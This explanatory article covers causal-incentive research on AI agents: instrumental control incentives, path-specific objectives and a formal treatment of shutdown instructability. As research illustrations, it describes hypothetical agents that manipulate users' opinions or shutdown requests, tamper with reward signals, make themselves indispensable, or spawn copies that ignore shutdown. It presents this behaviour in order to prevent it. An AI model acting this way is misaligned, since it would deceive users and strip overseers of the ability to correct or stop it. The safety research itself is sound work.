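# The Causal Incentives Working Group on path-specific objectives and human control of shutdown

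## The working group and its causal model of incentives

The Causal Incentives Working Group uses causal models to study AI agents and their incentives, and aims to design systems that behave safely and fairly. Ryan Carey, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded it in late 2020 with other researchers from Oxford and the University of Toronto. In May 2024, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) listed members at Google DeepMind and seven universities, including ones in Barcelona and Chicago.

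The group starts from the familiar worry that a system can meet its objective in ways nobody asked for. A system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, for example, can do well by catering to its users' tastes, but also by shifting those tastes towards something easier to predict. Incentives offer a way to foresee such behaviour without knowing how the system works inside. According to *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), it is enough to know the agent's environment and assume that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. The group begins by drawing the environment, because the same goal calls for different behaviour in different environments. A helicopter and an aeroplane, for instance, have different safe altitudes.

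### A diagram of the recommender

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), the paper that gives the model its standard form, uses the recommender as its running example. In the simplest version, the system picks the posts, the posts shift the user's opinions, and the posts and opinions together determine how often the user clicks. Posts, opinions and clicks are each a node, and each direct influence is an arrow, so arrows run from posts to opinions and from both to clicks. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting node.

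This becomes a causal influence diagram once each node has a type. The posts are a decision node, because the agent chooses them. The clicks are a utility node, because the agent is trained to maximise them. The opinions are neither, so they are a chance node, which the papers also call a "structure node". Unlike other arrows, those that point into a decision node show what the agent can observe before it chooses. In a fuller version of the example, the user's original opinions inform a model of those opinions, which the system uses to pick the posts.

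Influence diagrams are much older than the group. Decision analysts developed them to help people make better choices. Everitt and colleagues instead use them to predict what a system will do after training.

A diagram has no quantities, so the group adds them with a structural causal influence model, a hybrid that the statistician Philip Dawid proposed in 2002 under another name. Every node except the decision gets a function that computes its value from the nodes with arrows into it and a random term of its own. All the chance in the model comes from these random terms, so fixing them determines everything else. The agent supplies the function for the decision node. This function, the agent's policy, takes what the agent has observed and returns an action, possibly at random. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility.

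For example, suppose that apolitical posts leave a user's opinions moderate, that political posts polarise them, and that the clicks per session are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Posts shown | Clicks if opinions are moderate | Clicks if opinions are polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | 4 | 2 |
| Political | 5 | 8 |

Apolitical posts earn 4 clicks because the user stays moderate. The optimal policy is to show political posts, which earn 8 clicks because the user stops being moderate.

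### Interventions and nested counterfactuals

How much of that gain comes from changing the user's mind? Answering takes two pieces of machinery from Judea Pearl's theory of causation.

An intervention, written $do(X=x)$, forces a variable to a value. Formally, it replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$, so the variables that normally affect $X$ no longer affect it, while everything downstream of $X$ responds as usual. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), illustrates how intervening differs from observing with a sprinkler that works half the time and grass whose health depends on it. Someone who sees healthy grass should raise the probability that the sprinkler works from 0.5 to 0.9, but someone who transplants healthy grass onto the lawn learns nothing about the sprinkler, so the probability stays at 0.5.

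Here $O$ stands for the user's opinions, $U$ for clicks, and $O_d$ for the opinions the user would have had if the system had taken some other action $d$, with all the random terms unchanged. The nested counterfactual $U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks there would have been if the system had taken its actual action but the user's opinions had been $O_d$. If the actual action in the table is showing political posts and $d$ is showing apolitical posts, the user would have stayed moderate under $d$. A moderate user who sees political posts clicks 5 times, so $U_{O_d} = 5$.

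The real figure was 8. Of the 4 extra clicks from political posts, 3 depend on the change of opinion and 1 would have come anyway. In a post explaining the group's work, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same calculation as giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the chosen variable, and the other acts through every other route. If the first copy affects utility, the agent has something to gain or lose through that variable.

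### The instrumental control incentive

That difference is the definition. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative action $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa^D].$$

Here $pa^D$ stands for whatever the agent has observed when it decides, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an expected value. The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects from acting optimally. The left-hand side is the utility it would expect if everything stayed the same except that $X$ took the value it would have had under $d$. The condition covers every optimal policy because if even one of them gains nothing through $X$, the agent doesn't need to influence $X$ to act optimally, and so has no incentive to.

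Decision analysts already had a related measure called the value of control, the extra utility an agent could get if it could set $X$ however it liked. It overstates what drives behaviour because it includes variables the agent cannot influence. Carey and colleagues point out that, by this measure, a chess program always stands to gain from its opponent resigning immediately, even if it cannot bring this about. The recommender would likewise benefit from choosing its users' original opinions, which existed before it acted. An instrumental control incentive requires that the agent can both influence the variable and benefit from doing so.

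Computing nested counterfactuals for every variable in a system is laborious, and the necessary numbers are often unavailable. Everitt and colleagues proved that the diagram alone is enough for a first answer. A diagram with a single decision $D$ admits an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. For the recommender, the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on such a path, but the original opinions do not.

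The proof first shows that an incentive requires a path from $D$ through $X$ to utility. If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, changing the action cannot change $X$, so $X_d$ is just $X$ and the two sides of the condition are equal. If no path leads from $X$ to utility, changing $X$ cannot change utility, and the two sides are again equal. For the other direction, any diagram with such a path supports a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the one before, and every other variable is 0. The best action is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If $X$ is instead forced to the value it would have had under action 0, utility is 0, so the two sides differ and the incentive exists.

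A missing path rules out the incentive in every model that fits the diagram, but a path shows only that some model with those arrows has the incentive, and the real system may not be that model. If political posts in the table earned 8 clicks from moderate users too, the path would remain, because opinions would still affect clicks on apolitical posts, but the recommender would gain nothing by polarising anyone. How often a path comes with a real incentive was still an open question in Carey's thesis. The test also doesn't measure an incentive's strength, so it can't distinguish a recommender with a slight incentive to shift opinions from one that depends on doing so.

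The test is also restricted to a single decision, while most agents of interest act many times. One option is to treat the whole policy as one big decision, but then the test no longer shows which action an incentive belongs to. The other is to hold all the decisions but one fixed, but then whether an incentive exists can depend on what the fixed decisions are. Carey's example is a combination lock that opens on 9, 9. An agent that has entered 9 has an incentive over the second digit, but an agent that has entered 8 has none, because nothing it does next will open the lock. If the other decisions are treated as chance nodes, a missing path still rules the incentive out.

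### Why the arrows have to be right

All of this assumes that the diagram matches the real causal structure. An example from the appendix to Carey's thesis shows how much depends on this. The decision $D$ is 0 or 1, $W = D$, and the utility is $U = W + D$. The optimal action is 1, which gives a utility of 2. If $W$ is set to the value it would have had under action 0 while the action stays at 1, utility falls to 1, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive over $W$.

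In a second model, $W = D$ still holds but $U = 2D$. Action 0 still gives $W = 0$ and $U = 0$, and action 1 still gives $W = 1$ and $U = 2$, so the two models produce identical data whatever policy the agent follows. But $W$ now has no arrow to $U$. Setting $W$ back to 0 under action 1 leaves utility at 2, so there is no incentive. Only an experiment that changes $W$ independently of $D$ could distinguish the models. Under some earlier definitions of a causal influence diagram, either diagram could describe the same situation, which is why the group insists on a stricter definition.

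For the recommender, this means logs of posts, opinions and clicks may not be enough to tell whether the system benefits from changing people's opinions. Someone has to know, or find out, whether opinions cause the clicks or are only correlated with them. Everitt and colleagues consider this a limitation, but a partly manageable one, because many of the arrows follow from choices designers make when they specify the agent and its objective.

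A harder problem is that the answer can also depend on which part of the system is called the agent. Carey's example, credited to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is Q-learning, a standard training method in which a system estimates the reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system counts as an agent that maximises reward, the future state of the environment lies on the path from decision to utility, so the test flags it. If only the step that picks the highest estimate counts as the agent, the future state is not on the path, because the estimate is already fixed when the choice happens. The machine is the same in both diagrams and can do the same harm, so passing the test is reassuring only to the extent that there is good reason to draw the diagram that way. Carey leaves the question of how to choose to further research.

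### Means and side effects

The definition deliberately excludes influence that does not contribute to the agent's utility. An agent may therefore change a variable every time it acts well and still have no instrumental control incentive over it.

A well-meant repair can put the recommender in this position. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changes in the user's opinions then have no path to utility, so the system has no incentive to cause them. In the table, the system now compares 4 clicks for apolitical posts with 5 for political ones, both from a moderate user. It still shows political posts and the user still becomes polarised, but the polarisation no longer adds to the system's reward, so it has no reason to look for posts that polarise more effectively.

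Carey's thesis uses a separate term, "impact incentive", for influence of either sort. An impact incentive is present when every optimal policy leaves a variable more than some chosen distance from its value under a baseline policy. The graphical test is correspondingly looser. The variable and some utility node must both be downstream of the decision, but the variable doesn't have to lie between the decision and the utility node.

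Which of the two matters depends on the concern. If the concern is manipulation, removing the instrumental control incentive directly addresses it, and users remain free to develop new interests by themselves. If the concern is any drift in opinions, whatever the cause, Carey suggests penalising the agent for the distance between the user's opinions and a baseline. But the penalty creates a new path from opinions to utility, so the agent again has an instrumental control incentive, this time to keep the user's opinions from changing.

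In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) ask how to train an agent so that it has no instrumental control incentive over "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, even when the environment would reward it for influencing them. Removing such an incentive is not enough for an off-switch, because an agent that gains nothing by tampering with the instruction to stop might still ignore it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) therefore start from behaviour and ask what an agent has to do for a human to stay in control of shutting it down. Earlier researchers had discussed this problem under the name of corrigibility.

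## What is proved about path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues study cases where people can't or shouldn't fix a bad incentive in the usual way, by writing a better reward function. They call part of an environment "delicate" if it is both "subtle" (hard to specify a reward for) and "manipulable" (easily harmed by deliberate action).

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" lists five things that can make a state subtle. There may be no defensible way to rank its values from better to worse, as with a person's political beliefs. A ranking may exist, but designers may not trust themselves to write it down. A reward may be unenforceable. For example, if the state is the code that computes the reward, an agent that has rewritten the code no longer faces the penalty for doing so. The law may forbid the reward, as it might for a trading agent rewarded for moving a market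 price. Or the agent's role may rule out the reward, as judges are supposed to apply the law without weighing the political consequences.

Simply leaving the delicate state out of the reward doesn't help, as the recommender paid for clicks shows.

Farquhar and colleagues use a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment whose next state depends only on the current state and action. They split the state at each step $t$ into a delicate part, $Z_t$, and a robust part, $S_t$, which covers everything else. For a recommender, $Z_t$ could be the users' preferences and $S_t$ their loyalty to the service. Each part can influence the other at the next step, and both can affect the reward.

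### The objective and Proposition 1

A path-specific objective turns the nested counterfactual that the group used to diagnose incentives into the training target. Scoring a candidate action $a$ takes four steps.

1. Choose a default action $\bar a$, and assume some policy $\pi$ for the agent's later actions, normally the one it currently expects to follow.
2. Estimate how the delicate state would evolve after $\bar a$. These values, written $Z_{\bar a}$, are the natural distribution.
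3. Work out what happens after $a$ instead. Let $a$ change the robust state as it really would, but wherever the delicate state affects something, use $Z_{\bar a}$ in place of the real values.
4. Add up the rewards. The agent takes the action with the highest expected total.

Proposition 1 has two parts. Let $G$ be the diagram of the environment, and let $G'$ be the same diagram without the arrows that run into the delicate state from the action or the robust state, from the present step onwards. Then $G'$ admits no instrumental control incentive over $Z$, and the objective equals, up to a constant,

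$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

This is the utility of taking $a$ and then following $\pi$ while $Z$ behaves as it would have under $\bar a$. The constant is the utility of the default action, which is the same for every candidate and so does not affect the choice.

The first part follows from the graphical test. The action can affect $Z$ directly, or it can change the robust state, which changes $Z$ a step later. Cutting both kinds of arrow leaves no path from the action to $Z$. For the second part, cutting an arrow into $Z$ gives $Z$ the value it would have had under the default, which is the substitution in step 3. So an agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective in the real environment is optimal for ordinary reward in the modified one, and Farquhar and colleagues use the modified diagram to determine its incentives.

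The arrows out of the delicate state $Z$ stay, so the agent still adapts when something else changes $Z$. The arrows into $Z$ also stay in the real environment, and the paper warns that the agent may still affect $Z$ systematically as a side effect. The result also assumes that training has produced an agent that is optimal for the new objective. Farquhar and colleagues describe such an agent as not intending to affect $Z$. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) later distinguished intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from an instrumental control incentive.

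### The barging example

A small invented environment illustrates the objective. An agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can't get past while they are there. The agent can also push the person into the river, which gives no reward but clears the path. The person's position is the delicate state.

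A standard agent barges, then takes the short path, and scores 10. The path-specific agent scores its options with the person's position held at "path". In that calculation, barging doesn't move the person out of the way, so barging and then taking the short path scores 0. The long path scores 1, so the agent takes it. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent holds the position at "river" instead and takes the short path.

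Farquhar and colleagues also test an agent that acts at random 10% of the time. They compare the agents using a second score, which includes a penalty of 11 for barging to reflect what a designer would presumably want. The agents do not use this score to choose their actions.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | With barging penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
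| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, errs 10% of the time | Takes the long path, or the short one if it has barged by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

Readers can roughly check the last row by hand. Suppose an error is equally likely to be either of the two unintended actions. Once the person is in the river, the agent takes the short path with probability 0.9, takes the long path by mistake with probability 0.05 and otherwise tries again, which averages 9.53. From the start, it takes the long path with probability 0.9, barges by mistake with probability 0.05 and otherwise wastes a step, which averages 1.45. It barges in about 5% of runs, so the penalty lowers the average to 0.87. (If a random action can also be the intended one, the averages are 1.30 without the penalty and 0.92 with it.) An agent that kept aiming for the long path after barging by accident would average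 only about 0.45 with the penalty, because it would be giving up the 10 without preventing the harm, which has already happened.

In an example this simple, a designer could just include the penalty in the reward. The method is meant for cases where nobody knows what the penalty should be.

### Choosing the natural distribution

The barging agent uses a fixed state, the simplest of three ways to specify the natural distribution. The designer records the delicate state and holds it at that value, which is reasonable if it would have changed little anyway. A state baseline instead applies a rule for how the delicate state tends to drift, for example that people slowly grow fonder of what they already like. With a policy baseline, the designer picks a trustworthy policy and simulates how the delicate state would evolve under it. This is the most principled option, but it requires a good simulator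 of the whole system.

Any of these removes the incentive, provided that the substituted values don't depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. But a poor choice can still produce poor behaviour. If the ice-cream agent's default policy were to barge, then under the natural distribution the person would be in the river from the second step. Barging and then taking the short path would score 10, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the long path.

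Freezing a person's preferences also has a drawback. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a therapy chatbot whose designers learn what a user, Charlie, approves of while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on that frozen model can be expected to encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them. A state or policy baseline would let the substituted preferences change as his own would have, but it would still give the chatbot no credit for helping him change faster.

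### What experiments can and cannot measure

The score combines what happens after $a$ with what would have happened after $\bar a$, and nobody can observe both for the same person. Averages from separate experiments are sometimes enough, and *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the conditions under which they are.

Their example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Pneumonia leads patients to take antibiotics, and headaches lead them to take painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, while headaches affect it only through painkillers. Experiments can show how AZT would affect survival if patients took painkillers as they would have without it. They cannot answer the same question about antibiotics, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. The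 calculation therefore needs the pneumonia a patient would have with AZT for the direct effect, and the pneumonia the same patient would have without AZT for the effect through antibiotics.

Avin and colleagues call a variable a recanting witness if a path that counts leads to it from the cause, and both a path that counts and a path that doesn't lead from it to the outcome. If each variable has its own independent random term, experiments can identify a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. Farquhar and colleagues reverse the condition when they cite this theorem, writing that the effect can't be measured if there is no recanting witness. Their conclusion is still right, because the robust state one step after the action, $S_1$, is a recanting witness. The action affects $S_1$, which affects reward both directly, along a path that counts, and through the later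 delicate state, along a path that doesn't.

The proof rests on two models that no experiment can distinguish. Call the witness $W$, and suppose there are three equally likely hidden conditions.

| Hidden condition | Model 1: $W$ under action 0, action 1 | Model 2: $W$ under action 0, action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Second | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Third | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In both models, $W$ equals 1 with probability 2/3 under action 0 and 1/3 under action 1. But switching actions always changes $W$ in the first model, and changes it only a third of the time in the second. A path-specific effect that runs through a recanting witness can depend on that difference.

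In a simulator the problem goes away, because designers can run $\bar a$, record $Z$, and then run $a$ with the same random terms. Elsewhere they need further assumptions about how the two courses of events are related. Avin and colleagues mention linear models and effects over a single time step as exceptions. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) recast questions about causal pathways so that randomised trials could test them without nested counterfactuals, but this approach no longer matches the older one when there is a recanting witness.

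A bad estimate of $Z_{\bar a}$ makes the score wrong, but it doesn't restore the incentive to change $Z$. If the substituted values are the same whatever the agent does, the agent cannot raise its score by changing $Z$.

### Earlier proposals as special cases

Several researchers had already proposed something similar for particular problems. Farquhar and colleagues show that these proposals mostly differ in what they treat as delicate and how they fill in its values.

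Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider an agent that learns from a person's approval but can tamper with the signal, for example by pressing a button that raises every score. If the agent learns from the score of the action it took, it learns to press the button. Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from the answer. If it presses the button, the bonus goes to whichever action it asked about, so on average the bonus favours no action. Uesato and colleagues proved that the expected update is the same as it would be with untampered approval. The proof requires tampering to shift every answer by the same amount, and they note that many realistic kinds don't. In the terms of path-specific objectives, the approval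 mechanism is the delicate state, and the baseline is a fresh sample from the agent's policy.

Counterfactual reward, from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), also amounts to a policy baseline, because it scores the agent with the reward function that would have existed under a default policy. The frozen model of preferences that Everitt and colleagues suggested for the recommender is a fixed-state baseline.

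Context swapping fits less well. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) proposed moving each learner in a population to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it doesn't immediately benefit from the changes it has caused. But each learner returns to the same copy after a fixed number of steps, so swapping weakens the incentive to cause such changes without removing it. The copies also diverge over time, whereas a proper baseline starts again from the current state at each decision.

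The closest ancestor is a rule from Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, who credits the idea to the researcher Chris Olah. Let $B$ be the channel to ignore and $C$ the outcome. An action $A$ drawn from the agent's own distribution of actions, $d$, determines $B$. A second action $A'$, drawn from a candidate distribution $d'$, then determines $C$ together with that $B$:

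$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}_{A\sim d,\ A'\sim d',\ B\sim P(B\mid do(A)),\ C\sim P(C\mid do(A'),\,do(B))}[U(C)]$$

The distribution $d$ is optimal if no $d'$ scores higher than $d$. The definition is circular because the baseline is the agent's own behaviour, and the results can be odd. In Taylor's example, an agent can shut down at once, press its own shutdown button, make 10 paperclips (after which a human presses the button), or destroy the button and make 9. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips. If someone does, its utility is 10 for having shut down at once, 5 for having pressed the button itself and 0 otherwise. No single action is optimal. If the agent makes 10 paperclips, the button is pressed, and shutting down would then have scored 10. If it shuts down, the button is not pressed, and making paperclips would then have scored 10. The only optimal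 distribution gives these two actions equal probability, although both actually score 0.

Farquhar and colleagues avoid the circularity by requiring that the substituted values not depend on the agent's current policy. The standard convergence results for training also assume this condition. *Human Control* describes a related scheme, causal indifference, as another special case. Under causal indifference, an agent prepares for a shutdown instruction without trying to influence it.

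### From no incentive to safe

For any of these methods to make an agent safe, the delicate state must also be stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues say that the earlier proposals also needed this condition but had not acknowledged it. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. Similarly, requiring users to type "Delete my repo" before deleting a repository prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker.

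The puzzle box analogy can fail because an optimising agent doesn't act at random. It strongly pursues whatever its objective rewards, and doing so may reliably change the delicate state too. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the content that a user finds most interesting, given their current views, might also radicalise them. This is much like the repaired recommender that still polarised its user.

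Carroll and colleagues give a starker example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would be miserable as one, and left alone he never tries. An assistant is scored on his natural preferences, meaning those he would have without it. Because these favour poetry, it urges him to become a poet. He does, and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it is still scored on his natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues count this as an incentive to influence him, because their definition covers any objective whose optimal policies all change how a person's preferences evolve. In the working group's terms, this influence is a side effect. A stricter rule would forbid any change to the natural course of a person's preferences, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples the only optimal policy would then be to do nothing.

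Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, had already raised a related objection to an earlier version of the method by Carey and colleagues. In their example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players and earns money when they buy weapons. A player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive weapon overrates that weapon and buys it. To remove the system's incentive to exploit this, the designers have it predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons. This works when the choice is between an opponent with a plain longsword and one with a flashy sword. Both matches teach the player the same thing about fighting with swords, so with the ranking held fixed, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword.

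If the flashy sword is replaced with a flashy mace, a player who faces it comes away both overrating maces and knowing more about how to use one. To score that match, the system must predict what a player with the new knowledge but the old ranking would buy, and its data include no such player. The data fit equally well whether rankings or knowledge drive purchases. If the system learns that knowledge drives them, it predicts a mace sale whatever ranking the designers substitute, and it matches players against maces as before.

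This could be either of two failures. If rankings drive purchases, the system has estimated its objective wrongly, and a good enough simulator would correct the estimate. If knowledge drives purchases, the estimate is right, and the change in ranking is a side effect that the method was never meant to prevent. The designers could treat knowledge as delicate too, but a commenter on the post pointed out that each such addition leaves the system less able to pursue its goal.

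The researchers who had defined the incentive replied under the post and agreed that an agent can still influence a variable when the incentive is absent. They had added the word "instrumental" to its name partly to make this clear. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that stability is a serious requirement. One example of harm can disprove it, but they don't expect a general proof, because a manipulable state is by definition one that some behaviour would harm. They treat stability as an empirical matter of degree, and suggest that it might hold for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for those that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. The first suggestion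 is more convincing, because an agent is unlikely to rewrite isolated code by accident while doing its task. Their own radicalisation example, however, shows how a recommender could shift political preferences just by doing its task well.

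## What is proved about obeying a shutdown instruction

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues called an agent "corrigible" if it accepts outside correction, and listed four criteria that *Human Control* takes as its starting point. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

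The list is informal, and by 2023 no proposed training method met all four criteria even across simple examples. Carey and Everitt set out to define a version of the criteria precise enough to prove results about.

### The shutdown problem

They narrow the question to a single yes-or-no request to shut down. They expect this case to be central to the general problem of correcting a system, because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction. The model also covers long interactions by treating each moment as a separate shutdown problem, with everything the agent has done so far counted as its first decision.

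A shutdown problem is a causal influence diagram that contains the chain

$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U$$

where each arrow may pass through other variables. The agent acts ($D_1$), and the human then requests shutdown ($H=0$) or doesn't ($H=1$). The agent decides how to respond ($D_2$). Either the agent and any agents it has created shut down ($S=0$), or they don't. The human ends up with utility $U$, on a scale where 0 is neutral. Keeping $D_2$ separate from $S$ leaves room for an agent that tries to obey but has already created others that won't stop, and for a human who pulls the plug whatever the agent decides.

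The paper's example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Half of its users like the conversation and half dislike it. Without manipulation, the users who dislike the conversation ask the chatbot to stop and the others don't. If the chatbot manipulates them, the users who like the conversation ask it to stop instead. The chatbot can then obey or carry on, for instance by opening a new chat window. Carrying on is worth 1 to a user who likes the conversation and −1 to one who doesn't, and stopping is worth 0.

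| Chatbot's policy | User likes talking | User dislikes talking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't manipulate, obeys | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Doesn't manipulate, never stops | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Manipulates, obeys | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Manipulates, does the opposite of what the user asks | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. The first is obedience:

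$$P^\pi(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1$$

This rules out both the new chat window and the agent that leaves copies of itself running. Because the formula uses an intervention on the request, it covers even requests that the human would never have made. The version for "weak" shutdown instructability covers only requests that can actually occur.

Obedience is no help if the human gives the wrong instruction, as the users of the manipulative, obedient chatbot do. The agent must therefore also ensure, with probability 1, that the human is vigilant:

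$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[U \mid pa^H] < \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H] \implies H = 0$$

Here $pa^H$ is the information the human has when deciding, and $U_{S=0}$ is the utility they would get if the agent shut down. A vigilant human asks the agent to shut down whenever shutting down is better in expectation. They may also ask when they don't need to, so someone who always asks is vigilant however little they know. The more the human knows about what the agent will do, the fewer unnecessary requests they have to make to be vigilant.

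An agent can satisfy both conditions and still trap the human by making itself indispensable. Suppose it has arranged matters so that letting it run costs the human 5 and shutting it down costs 10 (again, the numbers are invented). A vigilant human has no reason to request shutdown, so an obedient agent keeps running and the human loses 5. The condition of caution closes this loophole:

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$$

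### Why the three conditions are enough

A shutdown instructable agent gives the human non-negative expected utility (Proposition 6). The proof has two cases for each thing the human might know, $pa^H$.

If stopping is better, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent shuts down, so the human gets exactly the value of stopping.

If stopping is not better, then by definition the agent's actual behaviour is worth at least as much to the human as stopping.

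In both cases $\mathbb{E}^\pi[U \mid pa^H] \geq \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H]$. Stopping the agent can't change what the human knew when they made the request, so averaging over everything they might know gives

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$$

where the last step is caution.

The argument does not depend on how the agent works or whether it maximises anything. Carey and Everitt count this as an advantage, because an outsider can test behaviour without access to the agent's internals. But the result applies to a particular pairing of agent and human, so the same chatbot could be shutdown instructable with an attentive user but not with a distracted one.

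### Stopping without being told

Vigilance requires constant supervision, which is often impractical. The alternative is an agent that decides for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown aligned if it is certain to shut down whenever stopping is better in expectation given the human's information, regardless of what the human has asked for. Together with caution, shutdown alignment also guarantees non-negative expected utility, and the proof is the same except that it omits the step about requests. Every shutdown instructable agent is shutdown aligned.

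The converse fails, as the last chatbot in the table shows. It manipulates its users, but it knows that manipulation flips their requests, so it can infer what they really want and do that. It stops for exactly the right users and earns them the same 1/2 as the honest, obedient chatbot. Obedience is the only condition it fails. It satisfies the formal condition of vigilance because no user is ever left in a conversation they should have asked to end.

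*Human Control* also gives conditions under which shutdown alignment does lead to weak shutdown instructability. The main one is that the agent remains unsure of the human's values, so that it can't safely overrule a request. This condition excludes the manipulative chatbot, which is never unsure of those values.

### If the human changes their mind

Even if both chatbots give users the same result, there may be a reason to prefer the obedient one. The researcher Alexander Turner proposed in 2020 that the reason to want corrigible agents is that they are non-obstructive, meaning they wouldn't get in our way if we wanted something else. Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to make agents non-obstructive.

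To make the idea precise, *Human Control* first defines an agent as weakly outperforming shutdown if

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}]$$

An agent is non-obstructive, for a given set of changes to the human's values and requests, if it weakly outperforms shutdown after every change in the set. The inequality must allow for a tie because an agent that always shuts down can only tie with shutdown, and the theorem below counts such an agent as non-obstructive.

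Suppose users make the same requests as before but now care only about being obeyed, so each gains 1 if the chatbot does as they ask and loses 1 if it doesn't. Every user now loses 1 with the chatbot that inverts requests. If it were forced to shut down, the half who asked for shutdown would gain 1 and the other half would lose 1, for an average of 0. The chatbot is therefore obstructive, though it was perfectly aligned with what users wanted before.

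According to Theorem 14, an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the human remains vigilant wherever they were vigilant before.

The proof of one direction reuses the proof of Proposition 6. The human's utility comes after shutdown in the diagram, so changing that utility doesn't affect whether the agent obeys. Changing when the human makes requests doesn't affect obedience either, because obedience concerns what happens if someone sets the request to "stop". The human remains vigilant by assumption. The first inequality in the chain above therefore holds, and that inequality defines weakly outperforming shutdown.

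For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take an agent that lacks one of the two properties and construct values under which it does worse than shutdown. If vigilance can lapse, there is some situation in which the human should request shutdown but might not, and in which the agent might keep running. Attach a large enough penalty to running in that situation, and the human would be better off with the agent shut down. If the agent can disobey, change the human's behaviour so that they request shutdown in a situation where it might refuse, and penalise the refusal. (Having the human always request shutdown also works, and makes them vigilant automatically.)

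The theorem partly confirms Dennis's suggestion. It doesn't cover a human who both changes their mind and stops paying attention. It also doesn't require caution, so an agent that has made itself indispensable can still count as non-obstructive.

### Four ways to train such an agent

The definitions allow Carey and Everitt to compare three earlier methods with one of their own.

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, compensates the agent when it receives a shutdown request, by an amount chosen so that it neither seeks nor avoids one. (Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* considers going further and making shutdown the AI's primary goal.) Before the request, a utility indifferent agent behaves as if it will never be told to stop. It therefore has no reason to prepare for shutdown, and may neglect a button that matters only then or build other agents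 that won't shut down.

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, fixes this. Let $R^N$ be the reward for the agent's normal task, and let $R^S$ be a penalty of $k$ for failing to shut down. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[R^N \mid do(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}^\pi[R^S \mid do(H=0)]$$

The agent plans for both instructions, so it would lose $k$ by making itself impossible to stop. The formula sets the instruction by intervention, so the agent gains nothing by changing which one arrives. The formula is a path-specific objective that blocks the path from $D_1$ to $H$.

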